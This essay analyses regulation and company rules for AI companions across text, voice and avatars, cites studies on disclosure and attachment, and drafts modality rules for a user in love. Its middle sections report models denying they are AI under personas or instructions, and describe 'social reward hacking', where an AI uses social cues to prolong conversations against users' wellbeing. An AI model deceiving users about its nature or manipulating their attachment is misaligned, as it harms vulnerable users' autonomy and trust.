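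Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI that infers emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere, it classes emotion recognition as high-risk, so developers must do extra testing and documentation. Under Article 50, whoever deploys such a system must also tell the people exposed to it.

The European Commission's guidelines classify voices, facial expressions and keystrokes as biometric data, but not written text, according to *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The rules therefore cover software that infers sadness from how haltingly someone types, but not software that infers it from what they type. The guidelines also distinguish observing an expression from inferring a feeling, so a recruiter's software may detect that a candidate is smiling but not infer that the candidate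 is happy.

Part of the reason for the ban was doubt about the science. Global Workplace Law and Policy's *The prohibition of AI emotion recognition technologies in the workplace* (2025) describes criticism that the technology lacks a scientific basis and that emotions are hard to define and depend on context. The Act's explanation also cites the imbalance of power between employers and workers. Both reasons seem to apply to text too, since a program that infers sadness from the message "fine." is also guessing. A better reason for treating text differently may be that people can choose their words more easily than they can hide a tremor, which would also explain why the ban covers keystroke patterns.

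Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires developers to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them. Anyone who deploys a deepfake, meaning a realistic imitation in images, audio or video, must disclose that it is artificial. The comparable duty for text covers only AI-written material published to inform the public on matters of public interest, and does not apply if the material has had human editorial review. An avatar with an invented face may not be a deepfake, because the definition requires a resemblance to something or someone that exists.

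The 2024 Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 50 and most high-risk duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties and giving some existing systems longer to add the markings. OpenAI started watermarking GPT-Live's audio on 31 July 2026, two days before the original start date, and the deadline may have influenced the timing.

In September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court issued guidelines that prohibit using AI to make or distribute a recognisable copy of another person's face or voice without their consent, according to Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026). A rule like this applies to voice and avatars but not to text, because imitating someone's writing style doesn't copy their face or voice. It would be relevant to a dispute like the one over Sky, but not to a user who had grown too fond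 of the voice.

### Rules tied to what the product does

California's companion chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), has applied since January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. The system must have a "natural language interface", which can be typed or spoken.

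The operator must tell users that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. It must also have a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users to crisis services. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

SB 243 has an exception for some voice assistants, but using voice is not enough to qualify. The exception covers a stand-alone speaker that acts as a voice-activated assistant, provided it "does not sustain a relationship across multiple interactions" or produce output likely to elicit an emotional response. A kitchen speaker that sets timers qualifies. If its maker gives it an expressive voice and has it bring up last night's argument and ask how things are now, it loses the exception and probably meets the law's main definition too. A phone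 app with the same voice doesn't qualify in any case, because it isn't a stand-alone device.

The law firm ZwillGen also reads the exceptions as excluding only systems that can't engage with emotional or sensitive subjects. The phrase about emotional responses is still very loose. A speaker that reads out a football result can produce a strong one, but legislators presumably didn't mean that kind of response.

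The California Legislature knew that some companion apps charge users for more control over a companion's appearance and sometimes its synthesised voice, because its own analysis quotes a description of them. Lawmakers chose to regulate the relationship between user and companion rather than those features. That fits their aim, since a teenager can discuss suicide with a chatbot in text alone.

In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed another law, SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported it. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), from 1 July 2027 chatbot operators that admit children must limit them by default to an hour per session and two hours a day. They must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot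 from "expressing or simulating romantic interest" in a child, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or claiming to be capable of emotion.

None of these bans mentions tone, but "simulating" romantic interest seems broad enough to cover a seductive tone. "Claiming" to be capable of emotion is harder to apply to tone. A sigh may give a child the impression that the chatbot has feelings, but a court might reasonably decide that a claim requires words.

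SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's specific duties towards users known to be minors, such as a reminder every three hours to take a break. California laws usually take effect on the 1 January after they are signed, so the old duties should still apply in December 2026. There may then be a six-month gap before most of the new duties start.

New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, is the most explicit about modality. New York State Senate's *Section 1700. Definitions* (2025) mentions "emotional recognition algorithms" among the technologies a companion may use and defines them to include the analysis of text, audio and video. This is much broader than the EU's definition, but using such an algorithm triggers no duty by itself. The law covers a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by doing three things:

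- It remembers earlier sessions and preferences to personalise the conversation.
- It asks emotional questions that go beyond a direct response to the user.
- It keeps up a dialogue about personal matters.

The operator must tell the user that they aren't communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours in a continuing one. The wording in Counsel Stack's *N.Y. General Business § 1702* (2026) allows this notice "either verbally or in writing". A voice product can therefore meet this duty by speaking the notice, and a text product by displaying it. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* also requires the operator to have a protocol for detecting suicidal ideation and self-harm and referring the user to crisis services.

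China's interim measures on human-like interactive services took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate a person's character and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction through text, images, audio or video. Customer service, work assistants and education are exempt if they involve no such interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) attributes the measures to official concern about emotional dependency, psychological harm and the exploitation of vulnerable users.

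Providers must not cater to users so much that they cause dependence and damage real relationships, which is close to OpenAI's rule on real-world ties. They must not offer minors a virtual partner or family member in any form. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a complete Japanese translation, shows how the measures adapt shared duties to different channels. After every two hours of continuous use, the provider must remind the user of the time through dialogue, a pop-up or similar means. Users must be able to leave through a window control, a voice command or a typed keyword, and the provider must not obstruct them by continuing the conversation. An avatar that responds to "goodbye" by looking hurt and asking another question would probably break that rule, as would a text companion that kept sending messages.

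China is also considering a separate set of rules for avatars. A draft published in April 2026 would require a "digital human" label on all virtual human content and ban virtual intimate relationships for under-18s, according to Reuters' *China proposes labelling digital humans and banning virtual intimacy for minors* (2026). Consultation closed on 6 May, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026) lists the draft as "processing consultation" from that date, with no adoption recorded. The intimacy ban would largely repeat the rule that already covers text. The draft's avatar-specific additions are mainly the label and protection for people whose personal information is used to make an avatar.

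### One assistant that infers sadness

Suppose an adult at home uses a companion app that remembers past conversations and often asks about the user's feelings. On Monday the user types, "My sister cancelled again and I've been crying." On Tuesday they say only "My sister cancelled again", in a trembling voice. On Wednesday their voice is steady, but they look sad on camera. Each time the assistant infers that the user is sad and answers more gently.

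| Rules | Typed words | Trembling voice | Face on camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, emotion recognition | None | Probably notice and high-risk duties | Probably notice and high-risk duties |
| EU, general notice | Say that it is AI, unless obvious | Same | Same |
| California | Say that it is AI if users could be misled; self-harm protocol | Same | Same |
| New York | Regular notice that it isn't human; self-harm protocol | Same | Same |
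| China | AI notice, time reminders, help in extreme distress | Same | Same |

The high-risk duties in the first row also depend on the EU's revised timetable. The FCC's ruling applies only if the app phones the user with an artificial voice, whether or not the user is sad.

The EU row includes "probably" for two reasons. First, a cascaded system converts Tuesday's remark to a transcript, so the language model never receives the tremor. Second, if the user said aloud that they had been crying, the model could infer sadness from the words alone, and that inference would apparently not be biometric even though the conversation was spoken. Two voice products that sound alike to the user could therefore have different duties because they were built differently.

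A model that handles sound directly may soften its reply without ever labelling the user "sad", so its maker could argue that it isn't a system "for the purpose of" inferring emotions. The drafting history slightly supports that argument. Bird & Bird's *What is an emotion recognition system under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* notes that earlier drafts also mentioned "states of mind" and "psychological states", which the final text omits. But Hogan Lovells reports that the Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems reject attempts to avoid the rules by calling anger an "angry attitude". A company that trains its model to comfort people who sound sad, and advertises this, would have trouble denying the purpose. The guidelines aren't binding, however, and Bird & Bird's *New EU AI Act guidelines* says that only the EU's top court can give an authoritative answer.

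The difference is much larger if an employer provides the same assistant to its staff as a wellbeing coach. Unless the medical or safety exception applied, the ban would probably cover Tuesday's and Wednesday's inferences but not Monday's.

California's and New York's duties are the same as written for all three days, but the form of the conversation can still affect how they apply. A reasonable person is more likely to mistake a prompt, expressive voice for a human than to mistake a block of text for one, so California's notice may be necessary in speech but not in text. In New York, an assistant that detects a tremor in the user's voice during a request for the weather forecast might ask, "Are you all right?" Asking an emotional question beyond the user's request is one of the state's three marks of a companion, though the same question would be an ordinary response to Monday's message.

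Sadness alone doesn't activate either state's crisis protocol or China's rule on extreme emotional swings, which requires providers to generate calming content and encourage the user to seek help. But a Chinese provider that detects a user sobbing has to act, and software that analyses the voice will detect sobbing more often than software that analyses a transcript. In the EU, the same voice analysis brings extra duties. A company could comply with both sets of rules, but one that wanted to avoid the EU duties might discard the user's tone and miss the sobbing.

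### The same harm in another channel

The EU AI Act's emotion ban stops employers from using AI to judge from workers' voices who is unhappy, but it doesn't stop them from making the same judgement from chat messages. Data-protection and employment law may restrict this. A worker who loses a promotion for seeming unhappy is harmed just as much if the software analysed text. Similarly, if a scammer impersonates a woman's grandchild, fraud law applies whether the scammer calls her in a cloned voice or sends an AI-written message, but the consent rule for artificial voices applies only to the call.

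For known minors, SB 243 requires operators to take reasonable measures against sexually explicit "visual material" and against the chatbot directly stating that the minor should engage in sexual conduct. These rules might not cover a chatbot that performed an erotic scene aloud without showing anything or telling the child to do anything. SB 1119's replacement provision covers engaging in obscene matter with a child and isn't limited to images.

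Rules tied to function have different gaps. New York excludes systems designed and marketed primarily for efficiency, research or technical help, even though people can fall in love with those too. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that SB 243's scope is uncertain for general-purpose systems, partly because it is unclear how many conversations make a relationship "sustained". ChatGPT and Claude are general-purpose systems, so companies and courts will have to settle that question for the products most people use, in both speech and text.

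## One set of rules or several: the arguments tested

Legislators have mostly regulated the relationship between an AI companion and its user, whichever channel they talk through. A company writing a spec can be more precise, because it controls the words, the voice and often the face. It could write identical rules for text, voice and avatars, keep the same principles but vary the defaults and safeguards, or write a separate spec for each.

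### Who holds which position

Hardly anyone defends rules that are identical across text, voice and avatar down to the length of a reply. Anthropic comes closest in practice, since its constitution has no section on speech. Support for a single rule is more common when people discuss one principle at a time. In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that every conversational model should say it is an AI when a user directly asks. They want developers to build this behaviour into the model itself, so that it holds in text, on the phone and inside other companies' products.

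OpenAI applies the same principles across modalities but varies other rules. It trained GPT-Live with the same infrastructure as its flagship models, aimed for system-level protections comparable to those for text, and added some only for voice. The ethics literature also leans towards judging case by case. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 studies of human-like chatbots and found no general verdict for or against them. Whether a human-like design was acceptable depended on disclosure, the setting, and whether users knew they were engaging in make-believe. Only six of the 22 studies were empirical, so the review mainly summarises arguments.

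Others would remove the human-like voice. In *The latest version of ChatGPT has a feature you'll fall in love*, the evolutionary ecologist Brooks (2024) advises OpenAI on preventing social relationships with ChatGPT, starting with "don't give it a voice". Brooks admits that this amounts to telling the company not to make its product. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, in *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* (Schneier on Security, 2025), would keep the voice but distort it. A contributor to the online discussion *What should the norms around AI voices be?* would outlaw any clear attempt to make people see a machine as human, and would scrutinise voices and faces most strictly.

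Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a separate spec for voice. OpenAI's shelved plan to allow erotica in text but not in audio came closest to a separate principle for voice.

### What a single set of rules protects

Shared rules make a product easier to predict. OpenAI argues that a public spec helps people tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature, and wants them to be able to point to the text when something surprises them. Most users will never read a spec, so they form their expectations from use. Someone who has learned in typed chat that ChatGPT won't pretend to love them will expect the same in voice, though they won't be surprised that spoken answers are shorter. Predictability is therefore a good reason to permit the same conduct everywhere, but it gives little reason to require the same replies.

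A model given the same rule in text and voice may still behave differently in each. Gausen and colleagues asked models in 20 different ways whether they were an AI, under 35 system prompts, and repeated each combination ten times. They also played the questions in six synthetic voices to the two models that could handle speech. GPT-4o disclosed that it was an AI more often in voice than in text. EVI, a model made by Hume, showed no such consistent pattern.

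Other conditions mattered more than modality. Giving a model a simple persona, such as a 20-year-old called Jane, could cut disclosure in text from almost 100 percent to under 50 percent. When the prompt told the models to hide what they were, every text system disclosed less than 1.5 percent of the time. Adding an instruction to always disclose didn't raise the rate above 25 percent. The models are older and each test was a single question, but the results show that a company has to test a shared rule separately in each channel.

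People might also switch to whichever channel has the most lenient rules. How much this matters depends on whether that channel can cause the same harm. Instructions for making a weapon are as dangerous in text as in speech, so a weak rule for one defeats a strong rule for the other. But if a model won't play a lover aloud because the concern is the voice, that rule still works when a user switches to romantic role-play in text.

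Developers are harder to constrain than users. A company that sells AI companions could generate replies under the looser text rules and have another firm's software read them aloud in a breathy voice. A rule that applies only to voice models would not cover this. The rule would have to depend on what the user hears, and part of it would have to go into the usage policies, because a spec covers only the model.

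Many sessions now mix channels. According to Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026), people can use the new voice models to manage long-running work by AI agents. A user might ask aloud for a travel plan, read it on a screen an hour later, and have parts of it read back in the car. OpenAI notes that when GPT-Live delegates a task, the result reflects the safety training of the model that did the work. If the two models followed separate specs, OpenAI would need an overriding rule about which spec takes precedence, so it would again have a shared spec, with two annexes.

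Accessibility produces an even harder case. *Natural Language Interface Accessibility User Requirements* (2022), a draft note from the web standards body W3C (World Wide Web Consortium), calls for a mode that speaks text while displaying it and highlights the words as they are spoken, because some people with learning disabilities need both. Every sentence in that mode is both speech and text. If the text spec allowed a sentence and the voice spec forbade it, the product would have to follow the stricter one, and someone who needs this mode would get less than someone who reads without help.

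### Why equal protection can require unequal replies

The argument for different rules starts from what a rule is for. A ban on encouraging a user's romantic feelings exists because of what those feelings might lead to, and the same sentence can encourage one person and discourage another. The effect of a reply, E, depends on its content, its delivery and the listener:

E = f(content, delivery, listener)

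Suppose a user tells the model, "I think I'm falling in love with you." Let E be the share of such users who come away believing that the model loves them back, and suppose the company limits E to 10 percent. The simplest version of the function is E = c × d × u. Here c is the share of ordinary readers who would conclude from the text of the reply alone that the model loves the user, d is the factor by which the delivery multiplies that share, and u is how many times more likely this user is than an ordinary reader to draw that conclusion. Someone who has just declared love might have a u of 2.

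All the numbers in this table are invented to show how the function works.

| Reply, with its value of c | Text (d = 1) | Even voice (d = 1.2) | Tender voice (d = 2) | Tender voice and smiling face (d = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm an AI and I can't love you back" (1%) | 2% | 2.4% | 4% | 6% |
| "Feelings like that can come from long talks" (2%) | 4% | 4.8% | 8% | 12% |
| "I'm so glad our talks matter to you" (4%) | 8% | 9.6% | 16% | 24% |

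A single limit permits all three replies in text, two in a tender voice and only the bluntest from a smiling avatar. The company can comply by changing either the words or the delivery. A voice model that keeps an even tone can say everything the text model can, and an avatar can look tender if it says no outright. For a user who hasn't mentioned love, u might be 1, which would halve every figure. Only the warmest reply from the smiling avatar would then break the limit.

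Some rules set a minimum effect on the user instead of a maximum. A model that warns someone about the highest safe dose of a painkiller has to make sure they remember it. In Chaiken's study, listeners remembered fewer arguments than readers did, so a voice model might need to repeat the number to protect the user as well as a text model that states it once.

Real effects won't multiply as simply as they do in the table. *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (2025), a study of synthetic Mandarin speech, found that a voice had more influence when it matched the words and weakened the message when it contradicted them, and that its effect varied by scenario. A tender voice might therefore undermine "I can't love you back", which would make the table's 6 percent too optimistic.

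*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) argues that a person's preferences and judgement also shift over a long relationship with an AI, partly because of how the AI behaves. The paper uses "socioaffective alignment" to mean aligning a system with human goals while accounting for how the person and the AI influence each other. In the function, a user's u might rise from 1 in January to 3 by March because of the replies in between. A limit on each reply would miss that, so a company would also have to track how a user's responses change over months.

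The function turns part of a dispute about values into a question about the size of d, which experiments can answer. It doesn't show that speech needs stricter rules, because if d were 1 for every voice, the same limit would permit the same replies everywhere.

### Whether a robotic voice would protect people

Schneier and Raghavan propose that all talking AIs use a ring modulator, the effect that gave the Daleks in *Doctor Who* their voices. They suggest a frequency of 30 to 80 hertz and a strength of at least 20 percent. The effect takes little computing power, works in any language and is recognisable within a second. They don't expect scammers to use it, but they think most AI speech will come from large companies that could adopt it.

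Their aim is to let people know whether they are talking to a machine. A ring modulator could do this well on a phone call, where there is no screen to show a label. It would do less for a user in love with ChatGPT, who already knows that it is a machine. Brooks points out that Siri and Alexa get huge numbers of marriage proposals without sounding human, though many are presumably jokes. Kirk and colleagues recall ELIZA, a simple text chatbot from the 1960s. Its creator's secretary had watched him work on it for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

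Disclosure corrects false beliefs, but a voice can also influence people who hold none. Kirk and colleagues call one version of this "social reward hacking", in which an AI uses social cues to get something its training rewards, such as a longer conversation, at the expense of the user's long-term wellbeing. An obviously robotic voice could do this too, though perhaps less successfully.

*What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a machine-like voice reduces an AI's influence on medical decisions. Its 81 participants read descriptions of patients' symptoms and chose one of three diagnoses. An AI voice then agreed or disagreed, and they chose again. Each participant heard both a human-like voice, with audible breaths and hesitations, and a flat synthetic one with lowered pitch. Apart from the hesitations, both voices used the same wording for each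 diagnosis.

Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7 percent of trials when the AI disagreed with them and in 1.2 percent when it agreed. Agreement also raised their confidence by about one point on a seven-point scale. Neither effect differed detectably between the voices. The results rule out a difference in confidence of more than roughly a third of a point, but they are too imprecise to rule out a large difference in how often participants changed their diagnosis.

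Participants found the human-like voice warmer and more trustworthy, but no more competent. This fits Yazan and colleagues' text experiment, which suggested that people follow advice because they trust the adviser's competence. It is also possible that neither voice sounded human enough to matter, since participants rated both as fairly artificial.

So a flat voice is probably poor protection against bad advice. But participants heard only short scripted recommendations, and the study didn't measure attachment, so it doesn't show whether a flat voice would slow attachment. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin read the MIT and OpenAI trial as suggesting that too much time with a monotone AI is bad for people, but the result it relied on is missing from the researchers' revised abstract.

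### Whether mixed evidence can justify separate rules

Gausen and colleagues call the move from text to voice a "discontinuous jump in risk". They base this mainly on research in which synthetic speech gave people a stronger sense of a person than text did, even when they knew it was artificial. That research supports a jump in how human a model seems, but doesn't by itself show a jump in harm. The trials of persuasion and attachment have found that differences between text and speech are small, uncertain or absent. A critic could fairly say that nobody has demonstrated the problem stricter voice rules are meant to solve.

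The lack of an average difference is less reassuring if the wording differed between text and voice. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, according to Gilbert + Tobin, the text version's messages triggered the emotional classifiers more often than those of either voice. Voice users may therefore have heard less emotional wording and become just as attached because the delivery compensated for it. This is speculation, and the classifiers couldn't detect tone. But because it is possible, researchers need to hold the content constant before they can estimate d.

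How strong the evidence for a rule must be also depends on how much the rule restricts users. A ban that no adult can lift is more restrictive than a default of speaking evenly to a user in love, which the user can change and the company can revise after a better trial. OpenAI says it imposes rules that could limit intellectual freedom only where it believes they are necessary for the broad range of people who use its models. A few small experiments are enough to support a cautious default, but they don't meet that standard for a separate ban on warmth in speech.

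### People who depend on speech

Strict rules for voice would be hardest on people who can't easily switch to text. *Pardon?* (2022), an overview of voice interfaces for blind and visually impaired people, describes a review of design guidelines from companies such as Amazon, Google and Apple. The guidelines recommended replies too short and simple for many blind users, who often remember longer sequences of words than sighted people. *Designing Conversational Multimodal 3D Printed Models with People who are Blind* (2023) cites research reporting similar complaints that assistants speak too slowly for many blind users, require human-style turn-taking and offer little choice of voice or reply length.

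People with impaired working memory need the opposite. They may be able to hold only two or three items in mind, according to a draft on voice systems in W3C's *Cognitive Accessibility Research Modules* (2026). The draft recommends pauses, plenty of time to answer, adjustable speed and a written log of the conversation. Short spoken replies are therefore a sensible default, but making them a fixed rule would help one group of disabled people and disadvantage another.

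Conversation can make a device more useful. In *What do Blind and Low-Vision People Really Want from Assistive Smart Devices?* (2025), a participant preferred talking through a restaurant menu with a device to having it read the text aloud. The study describes the ideal device as a conversational companion that users can trust. If designers followed Brooks's advice to withhold the voice, users would lose this kind of conversation. A robotic voice has drawbacks too. One reader of Schneier and Raghavan's essay, who has imperfect hearing, found the stronger of their two samples almost too garbled to understand.

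Separate principles would create a more basic inequality. Suppose a company let adults read a romantic story but its voice model refused to perform it. A sighted adult could read the story, and a blind adult could hear it in a screen reader's flat voice. Someone who can't read easily and doesn't use a screen reader would have no access to it. The company would be denying disabled adults something it considered acceptable for everyone else.

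Adjustable defaults avoid most of this problem, but not all of it, because someone who uses speech all day is also exposed to its delivery all day. If voices do have larger effects, blind people would benefit more than most people from a rule against exploiting those effects, as long as they can still set the voice's speed and accent and the length of its answers.

### Users who want a warm voice

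People who would allow a tender voice and people who would withhold it can both appeal to autonomy. An adult may prefer such a voice and be happier with it. Brooks, who would withhold the voice to prevent attachment, accepts that many people who badly lack non-judgmental company will get a lot out of talking to chatbots. Some of the work that Ferrario and colleagues reviewed argues that human-like cues can bring relief and make people more open to care. Much of the rest warns that the same cues encourage unwarranted reliance and false beliefs, which reduce a person's control over their own decisions.

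Gausen and colleagues distinguish what a system is from the role it plays. If a user asks, "Are you a human?", the model must say it is an AI. If the user asks, "Are you my girlfriend?", it may say yes, because it can play that role without denying that it is an AI. This lets adults enjoy a romance without being deceived. The distinction works less well for the user in love, who never set up a role and may be asking the second question in earnest. A yes would then encourage a false belief, even though the model hadn't claimed to be human.

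Kirk and colleagues add that a person's present wishes can conflict with their long-term good, and that the AI may have helped to create those wishes. If a user chooses a warm voice in the settings on the first day, that is fairly good evidence of what they want. Their request for more tenderness at two in the morning, after three months of tender replies, is weaker evidence, though it still counts.

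OpenAI's user-level defaults offer a way to respect the choice, because they change only on an explicit instruction and, as OpenAI puts it, shouldn't "quietly drift based on vibes". Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's own personalisation also should not override anything above a guideline, except to comply with the law. If an even tone towards a user in love were a user-level default, neither a whisper nor an automatic adjustment could change it, but the user could still ask for a warmer tone.

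### Whether the listener matters more than the channel

A typed message to a lonely 14-year-old may do more harm than a spoken one to a contented adult. Some of the studies that Ferrario and colleagues reviewed recommend particular caution with children and research into which users are most likely to see a machine as human. OpenAI's August 2026 update on relational interactions was about teenagers rather than a particular channel. In the table above, which uses invented numbers, being in love doubles the effect of a reply, as does a tender voice. The evidence does not rule out that the effect of a reply varies more between users than between channels.

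This is a good reason not to build a spec around modality, but modality is still worth considering because a company always knows whether its model is speaking, even though it often doesn't know who is listening. OpenAI acknowledges that a model rarely has full information about a user's situation. To find out who was lonely, a company would have to monitor people closely, perhaps by analysing their voices for distress, which could bring extra legal duties in the EU.

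Modality is a crude substitute for facts about the user, so a company that has those facts should rely on them first. It may know a user's age, and it certainly knows when someone has just declared love. A rule for that situation can be much narrower than a rule for all speech, so it wouldn't affect a blind user asking for a recipe by voice.

### Draft rules for the user in love

The following clauses apply one principle to all three forms.

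- **Principle, for every modality:** Do not lead a user to believe that you return their love, and do not deepen their attachment on your own initiative, whether through words, voice, timing, expression or gesture. You may play a romantic partner if an adult explicitly asks. Even then, say that you are an AI when the user asks, and never use the role to keep them from leaving or from seeing other people.
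- **Text default:** Say kindly that you are an AI and can't return the feeling. Don't add hearts or pet names.
- **Voice default:** Say this in your first sentence. Use the tone you would use with anyone who had had a bad day. Don't whisper, sigh or pause for romantic effect.
- **Avatar default:** Follow the voice default, with an ordinary friendly expression. Don't hold the user's gaze after you finish speaking, and don't look hurt when they leave.
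- **Safeguard:** If the delivery becomes romantic without an explicit request, the system restores an even tone at the next sentence and shows the reply as text. It does not end the call for this reason alone.

The principle would be a root rule, and the three defaults would be user-level rules. Choosing a speed, an accent, captions or longer replies would not count as a request for romance.

By default, the model should use blunter words in voice than in text, because a listener may take a tender tone as the answer. A listener who hears a gentle voice say that such feelings are natural may stop taking in the rest, while a reader can continue past a soft opening to the refusal two lines below. If the model refuses first, it can speak kindly without leaving the user in doubt. If the user later asks for a gentler tone, the model can soften its voice but shouldn't take back the refusal.

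### Checking the rules from recordings

A company could test the principle by measuring E directly. It would record the model's replies to the same declaration of love in text, voice and avatar form, then ask a separate group of people to judge each version and say whether the assistant seemed to return the user's feelings. Reliably distinguishing a rate of 4 percent from one of 8 percent would take about 550 people per version, which is too many for every update but reasonable before launching a new voice or face. Recruited strangers won't have feelings for the model, so the company should also include heavy users.

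Transcripts are enough to check the text default and to check whether a spoken refusal came in the first sentence. For both checks, a company could adapt OpenAI's existing test, in which AI graders look for disallowed content related to unhealthy attachment.

For the voice default, software could compare the reply's pitch, loudness, pace, breathiness and latency with recordings of the same preset voice consoling someone about a missed train. This would flag unusual replies but wouldn't show why they were unusual, since a voice may drop because the subject is sad. People would need to judge the flagged recordings, and could first hear them with the words made unintelligible so that they judge only the tone.

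For the avatar default, software could measure how long the character holds the user's gaze, how broadly it smiles and whether its expression changes when the user says goodbye. Reviewers could watch the video without sound and then with it. If it seemed flirtatious only without sound, the words or voice would be offsetting the impression the face gave.

The safeguard needs test calls in which the model flirts on purpose, and innocent calls for comparison. The company could count how many flirtatious calls the safeguard caught, how many seconds of flirtation the user heard first, and how often the safeguard interrupted an innocent reply. The innocent calls should include people with unusual speech and people who are crying, because a warm reply to them is often the right one.

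Checking real conversations is harder. Axios reports that OpenAI stores voice audio for 30 days and that users can delete it at any time. An auditor could therefore hear how the model sounded recently but not how its tone had changed over several months, which is how long attachment can take to develop. Keeping the audio longer would expose some of people's most private conversations. With a user's consent, the company could delete the audio and keep only measurements such as pitch and latency. These would show an auditor that the voice had softened over six months, but without the recordings it would be harder to find out why.
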